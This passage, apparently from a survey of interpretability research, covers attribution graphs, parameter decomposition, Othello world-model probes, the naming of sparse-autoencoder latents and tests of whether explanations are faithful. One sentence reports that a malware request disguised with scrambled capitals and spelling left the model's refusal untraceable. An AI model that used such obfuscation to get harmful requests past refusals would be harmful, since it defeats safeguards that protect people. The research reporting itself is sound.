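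In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. In the graph, one set of paths estimates the size of the sum and another works out its last digit. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the latents for numbers ending in 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, as the graph would suggest. Adding 9 to 9 would also give a last digit of 8. But when they reversed the latents for numbers ending in 9, the model answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would give a last digit of 2. They caution against reading much into the exact digits.

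Across many pairs of latents, the influence of one on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent in the original model. When the researchers made the same changes in the corrected replacement and in the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence about single steps than about long chains of steps.

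The tests on individual prompts are also fairly coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of latents and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. They kept the attention patterns fixed, so the tests could not reveal effects that depend on where the model attends. For a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but does not explain why the model attended to it. The researchers found that this omission made the graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

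Error terms can also hide the computation. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace the model's refusal to its source. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to a series of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, says that even on short, simple prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools.

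The cross-layer design could produce such artefacts. With ordinary transcoders, the graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. Cross-layer transcoders reduced the chain to latents in the first layer, because those could write directly to every later layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but only the longer one showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if this reinforcement happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful on that point.

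Researchers also choose which latents to group by hand into a single node. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. A node labelled "say 'during'" is therefore a group of narrower latents. Later layers may treat the group as one signal, but the label alone is not evidence that they do.

### Splitting the weights

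Parameter decomposition splits the network's weights instead of its activations. Attribution-based parameter decomposition introduced this approach, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made it easier to scale and better at recovering known mechanisms in toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a successor called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and applied it to a language model.

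VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece reads the activation along one direction, v, and writes along one direction, u. The pieces and a remainder, Δ, which training keeps small, add up exactly to the network's weights, so VPD cannot replace the network with a different function, as a transcoder can.

Many different sets of pieces can add up to the same weights. For example, a layer that copies two numbers, so that y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂, can be split into one piece for each number. It can also be split into a piece that copies their average to both outputs and a piece that adds half their difference to y₁ and subtracts it from y₂. VPD therefore also minimises the number of pieces needed for each input. If only one number is nonzero at a time, this favours the first pair, since (1, 0) needs one piece from the first pair and both from the second. If the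 inputs are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), it favours the second pair. The pieces therefore depend on the inputs that researchers run through the network as well as on its weights.

A second network scores how necessary each piece is on every token, from 0 to 1. The researchers then remove the unimportant pieces, wholly or partly, in random combinations and in the most damaging combinations they can find. Training penalises any resulting change in the model's output.

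This requirement rules out an obvious way to cheat, which is to invent a separate set of weights for every training input, each producing the right output, and declare only one set important at a time. That would reproduce the model's behaviour without revealing how it works, much like the transcoder that memorised p. But if the supposedly unimportant sets can be present or absent in any combination, they interfere with one another and spoil the output.

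In toy models with known mechanisms, parameter decomposition has recovered mechanisms that are spread over several neurons or heads, operate on features in superposition, or need more than one dimension. The largest model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 67 million parameters and four layers. They split its 24 weight matrices (excluding those that convert tokens to and from vectors) into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 stayed in use and an average of 205 were needed for each token.

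The pieces sometimes differ from the units that the architecture suggests. For example, one piece that helps form attention queries and another that helps form keys together direct attention to recent tokens across several attention heads, including one that researchers would ordinarily label the "previous token head". Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query pieces had little effect. Because the pieces are parts of the actual weights, Bushnaq and colleagues could also edit one by hand, which changed the model's predictions of emoticons.

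There is some evidence that the network limits the number of pieces. When the researchers provided between half and four times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (measured differently from the figure of 10,000). With transcoders, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size because of feature splitting. The stable count suggests that VPD does not reward subdividing the pieces further, though it does not show that each run finds the same ones.

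The decomposition is still far from a complete account. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71, and with all the pieces present but without Δ it was 2.72. Keeping only the pieces with an importance above zero raised it to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training compute. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces also matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for damaging removals and measured the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320.

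When they announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers considered the approach more or less ready for larger models. That remains to be shown, since the model they studied has 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

### What counts as a simple part

Without a simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as a single part that is necessary on every input. To prevent this, VPD limits each part to one reading direction and one writing direction, and penalises parts that are important on many tokens.

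The second rule matters because the first does not always separate different mechanisms. Suppose two mechanisms, uvᵀ and uwᵀ, read along different directions but write along the same one. Their sum, u(v + w)ᵀ, also reads along one direction and writes along one. If no token needs both mechanisms, each token needs just one piece whether or not they are merged, so counting the necessary pieces cannot distinguish the two descriptions.

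The frequency penalty decides it. A piece that is fully important on n tokens has a penalty proportional to

n log₂(1 + n)

If each mechanism is needed on 100 tokens, the merged piece has a penalty of about 1,530 and the two separate pieces have a combined penalty of about 1,332, so VPD keeps them separate. This is correct if the network was built from two mechanisms, but the weights are the same either way, and a different penalty could favour the merged piece.

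Parameter decomposition moves some of the researcher's choices into the definition of simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general measure of how simple a piece of computation is, and they regard their penalty as one option that worked well enough. They also point out that a short description of the weights used on an input only approximates a short description of the computation, which depends on how the pieces interact in the network's nonlinear parts.

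The network constrains a parameter decomposition more tightly than it constrains an SAE's dictionary. The pieces have to add up to the network's weights, and removing the unimportant ones has to leave its output roughly unchanged. Researchers still have to choose how strictly to test this, because small amounts of interference from inactive parts can make a decomposition that seems valid fail a strict enough test. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest basing the standard on the ablations people will realistically want to make. They add in a footnote that calling the pieces a network's true mechanisms requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

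## Where researchers' concepts and the network's variables differ

Researchers choose the names for latents and pieces of weight matrices, and a name can be wrong even if the network has the part it refers to. The best-documented mismatch between names and variables comes from a network that learned the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for the concepts that a human player would use, and these fit the network badly.

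### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of the squares played, with no information about the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time.

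To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time at every layer. Non-linear probes, which had a hidden layer, were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly. They also edited the activations until the non-linear probe labelled one disc as the opposite colour. Measured against the legal moves on the edited board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it.

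Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was wrong 0.4% of the time at the best layer. Their linear probes for black and white were wrong at least 25% of the time, somewhat more often than those of Li and colleagues.

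A little arithmetic shows why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = m × t

A linear probe can read m and t if each has its own direction, but no weighted sum of the two gives their product. The probe can still recognise empty squares, because they do not depend on whose turn it is. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that recognised all of them and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time. This is close to the 75% accuracy that Nanda and colleagues report for black and white.

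Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other, so both carry the same information. Other evidence favours "mine" and "yours". Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. To change a disc in the network's representation of the board, Nanda and colleagues only had to add one vector at each layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, about as few as the more complicated non-linear edits. The labels also suit the task, since the rule for legal moves is the same for both players.

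The first labels came from the researchers, and Nanda and colleagues call this an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". The failure of the linear probes was evidence against those labels, but Li and colleagues' interventions had not revealed the problem. Their edits worked even though the labels fitted badly, because in any one position, turning a white disc black is the same edit as turning one player's disc into the other's.

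That evidence counts only if one expects the network's variables to be linear. To illustrate the difficulty, Nanda and colleagues imagine a model that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call the neuron a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity.

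### What later work found in Othello networks

The corrected labels do not account for everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues also unexpectedly found directions for whether a disc had just been captured. In the second half of a game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. It may then use shortcuts, such as whether an empty square has the player's discs around it. But editing the network's representation of the board changed its predictions even late in the game, so the board description remains partly right there.

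A network could also hold a second copy of the board that the probes missed. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested this by removing the directions that a linear probe used for each square and training a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three labels. This is good evidence against another linear copy in that layer, although the test could miss a non-linear one.

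There is more than one way to describe the copy that researchers did find. Three possible labels for each of 64 squares make 192 directions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built these directions from a smaller set of parts. Their probe gives each square s a vector r and each label c a vector f, and computes a matrix B from the activation by a linear map. The score for a label on a square is

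score = rᵀBf

This probe was about 99% accurate with 56,582 parameters, whereas separate linear probes need 98,304. Another version, which also splits each square into a row and a column, did about as well. Edits based on any of the three descriptions left almost no errors in the predicted moves. Lee and colleagues could also recover the separate linear directions from their probe's parameters. They suggest that directions may be projections of a richer structure. The smaller parameter count is some evidence for this, but the intervention results do not favour one description over the others.

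Other networks also seem to learn the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and report that all of them learned the board's layout and had similar board features. But a network can carry information about the board without its predictions depending only on the board. Li and colleagues trained a second network on championship games, and their best non-linear probe recovered the board with an error of 9.4%. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes work by Vafa and colleagues on an Othello network trained on championship games, which can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. "The position on the board" is therefore a poor description of what determines that network's predictions.

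Cao and colleagues used linear probes on the network trained on random games. The probes distinguished legal moves from illegal ones, and also separated three ways of breaking the rules, such as playing on an occupied square. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether changing the directions the probes found makes the network break the rules, so the result shows only that these distinctions can be read from the network.

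Because the true board is available for every position, researchers also use such networks to test SAEs. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) did this with SAEs trained on chess and Othello networks. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, earlier work on an Othello SAE looked for single latents that accurately classified one state of one square, and found them for only 33 of the 192 states. A low count could mean that the SAE missed the network's features, or that those features are not single square states. The post instead measures whether one can reconstruct the whole board with the SAE.

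### How a latent gets its name

In the Othello work, researchers chose the concepts and then looked for them in the network. With SAEs, they find the latents first and then ask a language model to describe what the passages that most strongly activate a latent have in common. They usually score a description by having a second model use it to predict the latent's activity on other passages, then correlating the predictions with the actual activity.

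The procedure uses only the texts that activate the latent. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that the resulting name does not depend on what the latent does to the model's behaviour. A description can also score highly when the latent misses many examples of the concept. Suppose 1% of passages are about tea, and a latent is active on half of them. Only about one in 200 of the passages on which it is inactive will be about tea. If the test mixes activating passages with random inactive ones, "tea" will score very well even though the latent misses half of all the passages about tea.

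A description based on a latent's strongest activations may also leave out the weaker ones. Bricken and colleagues suspected that some of their latents still responded to unrelated things when only weakly active. Ronge and colleagues found an extreme case in a public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, where a latent labeled as discussions of climate change was active on 96.67% of tokens. Most of those activations are unlikely to represent climate change.

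### Latents that stay silent

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often latents activate on inputs that seem to fit them. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that activated it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new ones like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activated it. GPT-4.1-mini did not see a description of the latent, so a badly worded description could not cause a low score.

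The researchers sampled 10,000 latents from an SAE with about a million, trained on the middle of Gemma 2 2B. After they removed rare latents and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples, 2,061 remained. Most had high sensitivity. But among the 1,347 with a description score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. A latent named "harmful requests" could therefore have a high description score and still fail to activate on most harmful requests.

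Poor imitation is unlikely to explain why some of the new passages failed to activate a latent. Tian and colleagues asked people to compare passages with a latent's original examples without telling them where each passage came from. They judged 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it. Some of these latents may still reliably track a narrower property that the readers did not notice.

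Average sensitivity was lower for larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 for SAEs with a million latents compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. The filtering favoured common latents with simple triggers, so these averages may not hold for other latents.

### Latents that respond to the wrong things

Ronge and colleagues studied the opposite failure, using public SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 latents per layer. They began with a layer 18 latent named "mentions of coffee and related terms", which behaved as its name suggests. It responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and when they strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

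A latent in layer 29 named "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". A latent named after Morocco likewise responded to "morsel" and "morals".

Ronge and colleagues think such cases undermine the claim that SAEs extract human concepts. These cases are weaker evidence against the latents themselves. The activations and the steering both suggest that the layer 29 latent tracks the token "coff", and labeling it that way would make its behavior much less puzzling.

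In other cases a better name is harder to find. One latent, described as "drinks, particularly wine and coffee", did not activate on the word "coffee" alone but did activate after "cup of" and "drank", even when the next word was "poison". Ronge and colleagues also compared five coffee latents from layer 18. They wrote a list of ten terms to fit each latent's description and measured all five latents on every list. The intended latent responded most strongly of the five on only two lists.

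These selected examples show that latents with the same name can behave differently, but not how often names fail. Three latents in different layers had the same description, "references to coffee", yet they responded to different parts of a text and had different effects when the researchers steered with them.

### Five meanings of "monosemantic"

Researchers often say that a good latent is monosemantic, or has a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a position paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, distinguishes five criteria behind the word:

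- The unit is active on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description covers its behaviour.
- It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
- It does not divide into smaller components.

A variable can meet one of the criteria and fail another. The 82 latents in the sensitivity study have activating examples coherent enough to earn a high description score, but the latents do not reliably detect the concept. The "coff" latent has a short description, but coffee and coffins are not a coherent topic. In the toy network with the output y = 3q, the number p could detect the language of a text perfectly and have no causal role. In the network that computes 5 × ReLU(blue + square − 1), a latent for "blue square" has a single causal role, although the concept divides into a colour and a shape.

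The position paper proposes that some of these criteria are inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic, while others describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. It treats two conditions as essential. The unit must correspond to a single causally relevant variable, and dividing it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. By this standard, "blue square" qualifies if the aim is to explain the output, but it may not if the aim is to explain how the network detects blue squares. Whether it qualifies therefore still depends partly on the question a researcher asks.

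### Readable latents in untrained networks

Heap and colleagues found readable latents even in networks that had learned nothing (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025), so readable latents are not a reliable sign of what a network has learned. Flexible alignment maps similarly succeed on untrained networks.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and others used a trained network but randomised the SAE. Their barely trained SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones, so good scores are weak evidence that SAE training found the right directions. Heap and colleagues' result implies that good scores are also weak evidence that the network learned anything.

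The latents in an untrained network may still reflect real structure in the text. A transformer with random weights gives each token its own vector and passes it through the layers, so an SAE could find a direction for the word "coffee" and a language model could name it correctly. Li and colleagues found something similar in an untrained Othello network. Its top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time, but a linear probe on its first layer mislabelled only 26.7% of squares, compared with 47% for always answering "empty". They didn't find this surprising, because even a random network preserves some information about the moves. The probes' directions also formed a jumbled version of the board's grid.

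If this reply is right, the names can be accurate, but researchers can't infer from a good name alone that the network learned the feature. To make that inference, they need a measure on which trained and untrained networks differ. In Othello, the error of non-linear probes is one such measure, because it was never below 25.4% on the untrained network but fell to 1.7% on the trained one. For SAEs, stability across training runs may be another, since it collapsed when Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights.

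### Parts without a human name

Some parts may have no human name because they track something about the network's own processing. Several studies had reported "dense" latents, which are active on more than 10% or even 50% of tokens, but it was unclear whether these were artefacts of the SAE. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that they reflect real computation. Its categories include latents that track a token's position and latents that track entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's prediction is. A program that looks for a common topic in the examples that activate a latent most strongly could easily miss either kind. The supposed climate change latent may also track something about the network's processing, though Ronge and colleagues did not find out what it represents.

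The lack of a name for a part is not evidence that the network doesn't use it. Neither of the position paper's two essential conditions requires a short description. The Othello network would have used the distinction between "mine" and "yours" in the same way even if nobody had thought of those labels. But a name gives researchers a compact way to predict when a part will be active and to tell other people about it.

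Examples can sometimes show people what a latent responds to without a verbal description. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested this with SAE latents from six vision models. They showed people nine images that strongly activated a latent, with heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. Some participants then clicked where they expected the latent to be active on a new image, and others described it in words. The median score for clicking was between 71 and 86 for every model, where 50 is chance. Colin and colleagues note that people can predict where some latents will be active even when the latents can't be described.

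Across the six models, however, the clicking scores correlated at 0.84 with how well the descriptions matched the images. That comparison uses only model averages, so it does not show how many individual latents people can predict but not name. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they did on either task. They were most confident about the latents of DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between people's descriptions.

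## Criteria for calling an explanation faithful

People can confidently misjudge a latent, so researchers need tests that do not depend on how clear an explanation seems. No test directly measures whether an explanation is faithful to how the network produces its output, and each available test rules out some mistakes but misses others.

### Outputs and circuits

The least demanding test compares outputs on ordinary inputs, usually by accuracy or average error. It can detect an explanation that computes the wrong function, but not one that produces the right outputs through the wrong causal structure. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A system computes m = 2x + 1 and then y = 1.5m + 0.5. An explanation in which m has no effect on y, and y = 3x + 2 is computed directly from x, still gives the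 correct m and y for every x.

Researchers judge circuits by three further criteria, which Wang and colleagues set out in their study of how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification. M is the whole network, C is the proposed circuit, and F(S) is the network's average performance when a researcher ablates everything outside a set of parts S.

- Faithfulness (in a narrower sense than the general one): F(C) is close to F(M).
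- Completeness: for every subset K of the circuit, F(C without K) is close to F(M without K).
- Minimality: for every part v of the circuit, there is some set K of the other parts such that removing v after K changes performance a lot.

Suppose a network outputs the larger of two neurons, p and q, which both copy an input x. A third neuron, r, has no effect. Performance is the output when x is 1, and ablating a neuron sets it to 0. The circuit containing only p is faithful because it outputs 1, as the full network does. It is not complete, because removing p lowers the circuit's output to 0, while the network still outputs 1 through q. The circuit containing both p and q is complete. It is also minimal, because removing either neuron lowers the output from 1 to 0 once the other is gone. Adding r would keep the circuit faithful and complete but not minimal.

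Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over when researchers ablate the main ones. Checking completeness fully takes a lot of computation because a circuit of 26 parts has about 67 million subsets, so researchers sample subsets or search for those with the largest gap. Even a circuit that passes all three tests may have a wrong label on every part, because the tests show which parts matter but not what they compute.

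Scores for sufficiency alone can be high for very different circuits. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the same task in GPT-2 small. Each trial ran the model on a corrupted prompt, copied in the circuit's activations from the clean prompt, and calculated

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) ÷ (clean score − corrupted score)

The score measures how strongly the model prefers the right name to the wrong one, and Asiaee limited recovery to values between 0 and 1. Three heads recovered 96.4% on average and thirteen recovered 97.2%, so recovery barely distinguishes the smaller circuit from one more than four times its size.

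### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests the labels given to a circuit's parts as well as the choice of parts. If a part computes only a certain property of the input, its activations on any two inputs that share the property should be interchangeable. The researcher therefore replaces the activation of each part in the hypothesised circuit with its activation on a random input that shares the relevant property, and gives parts outside the circuit activations from arbitrary inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should maintain its performance. The usual score is the share of performance that remains, where 1 is the untouched network and 0 is a baseline with randomly shuffled inputs or outputs.

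In the hand-built equality network, h₁ and h₂ together record whether the left pair match. The left pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) are both mismatches, and they set (h₁, h₂) to (0, 1) and (1, 0) respectively. Swapping one set of values for the other leaves h₁ + h₂ at 1 and the output unchanged, so the hypothesis that the neurons record this together passes. If the hypothesis is instead that h₂ records it alone and h₁ is irrelevant, scrubbing gives h₁ a value from an arbitrary input. When the left pair is (1, 0), this often changes h₁ from 1 to 0, and the network computes its output as if the pair matched.

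Causal scrubbing swaps activations in ways that should not change the network's answer, whereas many interchange interventions should change it in a predicted way. Scrubbing therefore tends to pass hypotheses that are too detailed. If a hypothesis says that a part depends on every detail of the input, no two inputs are interchangeable, so the test changes nothing and the hypothesis gets a perfect score. Errors on different inputs can also cancel out when the score is averaged.

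### What each criterion catches

The table adds the criteria from earlier sections, such as interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Description length is the number of bits needed to write down an explanation, given shared background knowledge.

| Criterion | Measure | An error it catches | An error it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching outputs | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | An algorithm for a different function | The right function by the wrong route |
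| Circuit faithfulness | Performance with everything else ablated | A missing part that the task needs | A missing backup |
| Circuit completeness | Gap between circuit and network after the same removals | A missing backup | A superfluous part |
| Circuit minimality | Effect of removing each part after some others | A superfluous part | A wrong label |
| Causal scrubbing | Performance after swaps that should not matter | A label that omits a distinction the network uses | A label so detailed that it allows no swaps |
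| IIA | Share of swaps with the predicted output | A variable that one can read but that has no effect | A parasite feature |
| Predicting unseen interventions | Accuracy on new kinds of input or intervention | A map that works for only one set of names | An error that the new cases do not touch |
| Stability across seeds and methods | Share of parts that recur, or have the same effects | Axes that one training run happened to choose | A combination such as "blue square" that every run learns |
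| Comparison with an untrained network | Difference in score between trained and random weights | A map that supplies the algorithm itself | A learned feature that later layers ignore |
| Description length | Bits needed to state the explanation | A memorised list of cases | A short algorithm that the network does not run, such as counting in a network that sorts |

The comparison with an untrained network is fair only if researchers repeat the whole search on it, including training any map or dictionary. A map trained on one network and tested on another would probably fail for uninteresting reasons.

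### Three kinds of causal claim

Joshi and colleagues argue that many disputes about faithfulness arise when researchers support one kind of claim with evidence for another. They borrow a ladder of questions from Judea Pearl. The observational question is whether A goes together with B. The interventional question is whether changing A changes B, usually on average over a set of inputs. The counterfactual question is whether, on a particular input, B would have been different if A had been different.

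Evidence on one rung of the causal hierarchy does not settle questions on the next. A latent might be active whenever a model refuses a request because an earlier layer causes both the activity and the refusal. Researchers can rule this out only by changing the latent, not by observing it. Similarly, the average effect of changing a latent reveals little about its effect on particular outputs. Suppose ablating a latent turns ten refusals into answers and ten answers into refusals. The refusal rate stays the same, even though twenty outputs depended on the latent.

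Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too strong for claims about activations. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with a single activation changed, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Their objection is more convincing for higher-level variables. A claim about what would have happened "if the model had not taken her for a scientist" does not specify what else to hold fixed, and this choice can reverse the answer, as it did with the comparing and copying circuits.

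A claim to have found *the* mechanism needs still more evidence. Patching a part may show that it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, but separate tests must show that the behaviour fails without it and rule out alternatives. Even evidence from the right rung may fit several explanations, so Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state which explanations their evidence cannot tell apart.

A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 used wording that readers could take to claim more than the method supports, such as "the circuit" for the result of a patching experiment. Language models classified the claims, with only moderate agreement, and the scheme counted "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use it to mean that information can be decoded. Excluding mismatches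 that depend only on such conventions lowers the share from 53.5% to 47%. The study measures how easily readers could misunderstand the papers and does not show that the findings are wrong.

### Trying the tests on known systems

To check whether a test of explanations works, we need systems whose correct explanations are known. Méloux and colleagues assembled ten, including a simulated gas, a population of predators and prey, a logic circuit, a small transformer compiled from a known program, and the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor. For each one, they wrote out a correct high-level model and the map that connects it to the low-level system. They spoiled the model, the map or the conditions under which it holds, and ran more than thirty measures on the correct and spoiled versions.

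Measures of output agreement, information content and compression did not reliably distinguish the two. Measures based on interventions did best, especially the causal abstraction error (CAE), which Méloux and colleagues introduce. Each trial intervenes on the system, makes the matching intervention on the explanation, and measures the distance between the explanation's values and the system's translated values. CAE is the average of these distances. It can compare intermediate variables, whereas IIA checks only the output. Some trials also scramble the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. If those parts are irrelevant, as the explanation implies, scrambling them should change nothing.

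They also built six small systems, each with a subtly wrong explanation, and tested every measure over 100 runs. CAE detected all six errors and IIA detected two. In one system, the output is 1 if m is 1 or if exactly one of two hidden variables, a and b, is 1. The explanation includes only m. Since a and b stay at zero unless someone changes them, they never affect the output in ordinary runs. CAE detected this error by scrambling a and b, and missed it when the researchers turned that step off.

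The comparison with IIA is harder to interpret. In one case where CAE registered an error and IIA did not, the system computes m = 2x and z = m + 3, and the explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Setting m to 6 gives z = 9 in the system and 7 in the explanation. But multiplying the system's m by 1.5 before comparing makes the explanation exact. The explanation has the wrong units for m but the right causal structure, so accepting it, as IIA does, is arguably correct. CAE rejects it because the researchers had fixed the map between the system's m and the explanation's m in advance.

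IIA also reportedly failed to reject the explanation in which x affects m but m does not affect y. This is surprising because an ordinary interchange intervention should expose the error. With x = 0 as the base and x = 1 as the source, swapping m makes y = 5 in the system, while the explanation predicts 2. The result may depend on how swaps were chosen in the version of IIA tested.

The ten larger systems provide little evidence about the scrambling step, because only two of them have parts that the correct explanation omits. All ten also come with a map, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that CAE alone cannot prevent someone from designing a complicated map that passes.

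About 30 random interventions were enough to detect most of the spoiled explanations. But if an explanation is wrong on only 1% of interventions, 30 trials will miss the error about 74% of the time. In the compiled transformers, the number of trials needed grew in proportion to the rarity of the error, and network size had no separate effect.

### What a score averages over

Any such score is an average over particular inputs and interventions. Asiaee proposes that researchers declare both in advance and report a confidence interval. For a number of trials n fixed beforehand, a standard interval for a score between 0 and 1 extends on either side of the observed average by

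√(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n)

where δ is the accepted chance of error. With 1,000 trials and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.043. The formula fails if a researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, as often happens in practice. Asiaee therefore uses intervals that remain valid however often someone looks. They also allow researchers to concentrate on likely failures, as long as they reweight the results to match the declared interventions.

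Asiaee treated smaller versions of a handwritten-digit classifier as explanations of the full network. The best version kept the 256 units, out of 512 in the second hidden layer, whose activity varied most. In each trial, every retained unit had some probability of taking its value from another image, in both the full and the smaller network. The two networks chose the same digit 99.0% of the time when that probability was 0.1 and 68.9% of the time when it was 0.5.

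Both figures are correct. In the milder test, Asiaee could certify at least 90% agreement after only 64 trials, while in the harsher one none of the reduced networks reached 90%. Statistics can be used to estimate each score precisely, but not to decide how severe the swaps should be. Asiaee likewise distinguishes estimating a score reliably from knowing that it captures the causal structure of interest.

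An average can also hide where an explanation fails. Li and colleagues look for such failures with the grouping method that revealed a missing variable in their logic task. They require swaps to work for at least 98% of the pairs in a group, and train a classifier to assign new inputs to a group.

They applied the method to Gemma 2 2B on prompts that list ten events, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then ask who filled a cup. They hypothesized that the model stores the position of the relevant event and uses it to retrieve the name. Swaps worked in both directions for only 24% of pairs, and the hypothesis held mainly when the event was one of the first three or the last. When they sorted new inputs by this rule, IIA was 90% within the group where the hypothesis held, and 98% when the classifier used SAE latents instead of positions. The evidence supports a claim about those inputs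 much better than one about the whole task.

Sorting inputs into groups can also make a poor hypothesis look good. In Llama 3.1 8B, Li and colleagues examined a subspace meant to represent the language spoken in a city. IIA was 14.3% overall but about 98% within a group of mostly English-speaking cities and within another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones. Two cities in the same group usually share a language, so a swap between them should leave the answer unchanged, and even a subspace with no information about language could score well. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general, which is consistent with the high scores within groups.

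Thresholds cause a related problem for claims about features. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, studied artificial data whose true features are known. They count a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some direction in the dictionary reaches a threshold. When they trained small dictionaries with three seeds, 55% of the features were recovered with some seeds but not others. The average similarity between each feature and its best match changed by at most 0.0054, so features crossed the threshold because of changes that were small or offset one another.

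They also derive certificates that guarantee that a feature keeps its status if the dictionary changes only a little. If every direction has length one and moves by at most 0.15, no feature's best similarity can fall by more than 0.15, so a feature with a similarity of 0.9 stays above a cut-off of 0.7. The certificates never failed in their tests, but dictionaries from different training runs were too far apart for the certificates to guarantee anything useful. The work is a preprint by independent researchers, AI agents drafted most of it, and no outside mathematician has checked the proofs.

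### Choosing among explanations that fit

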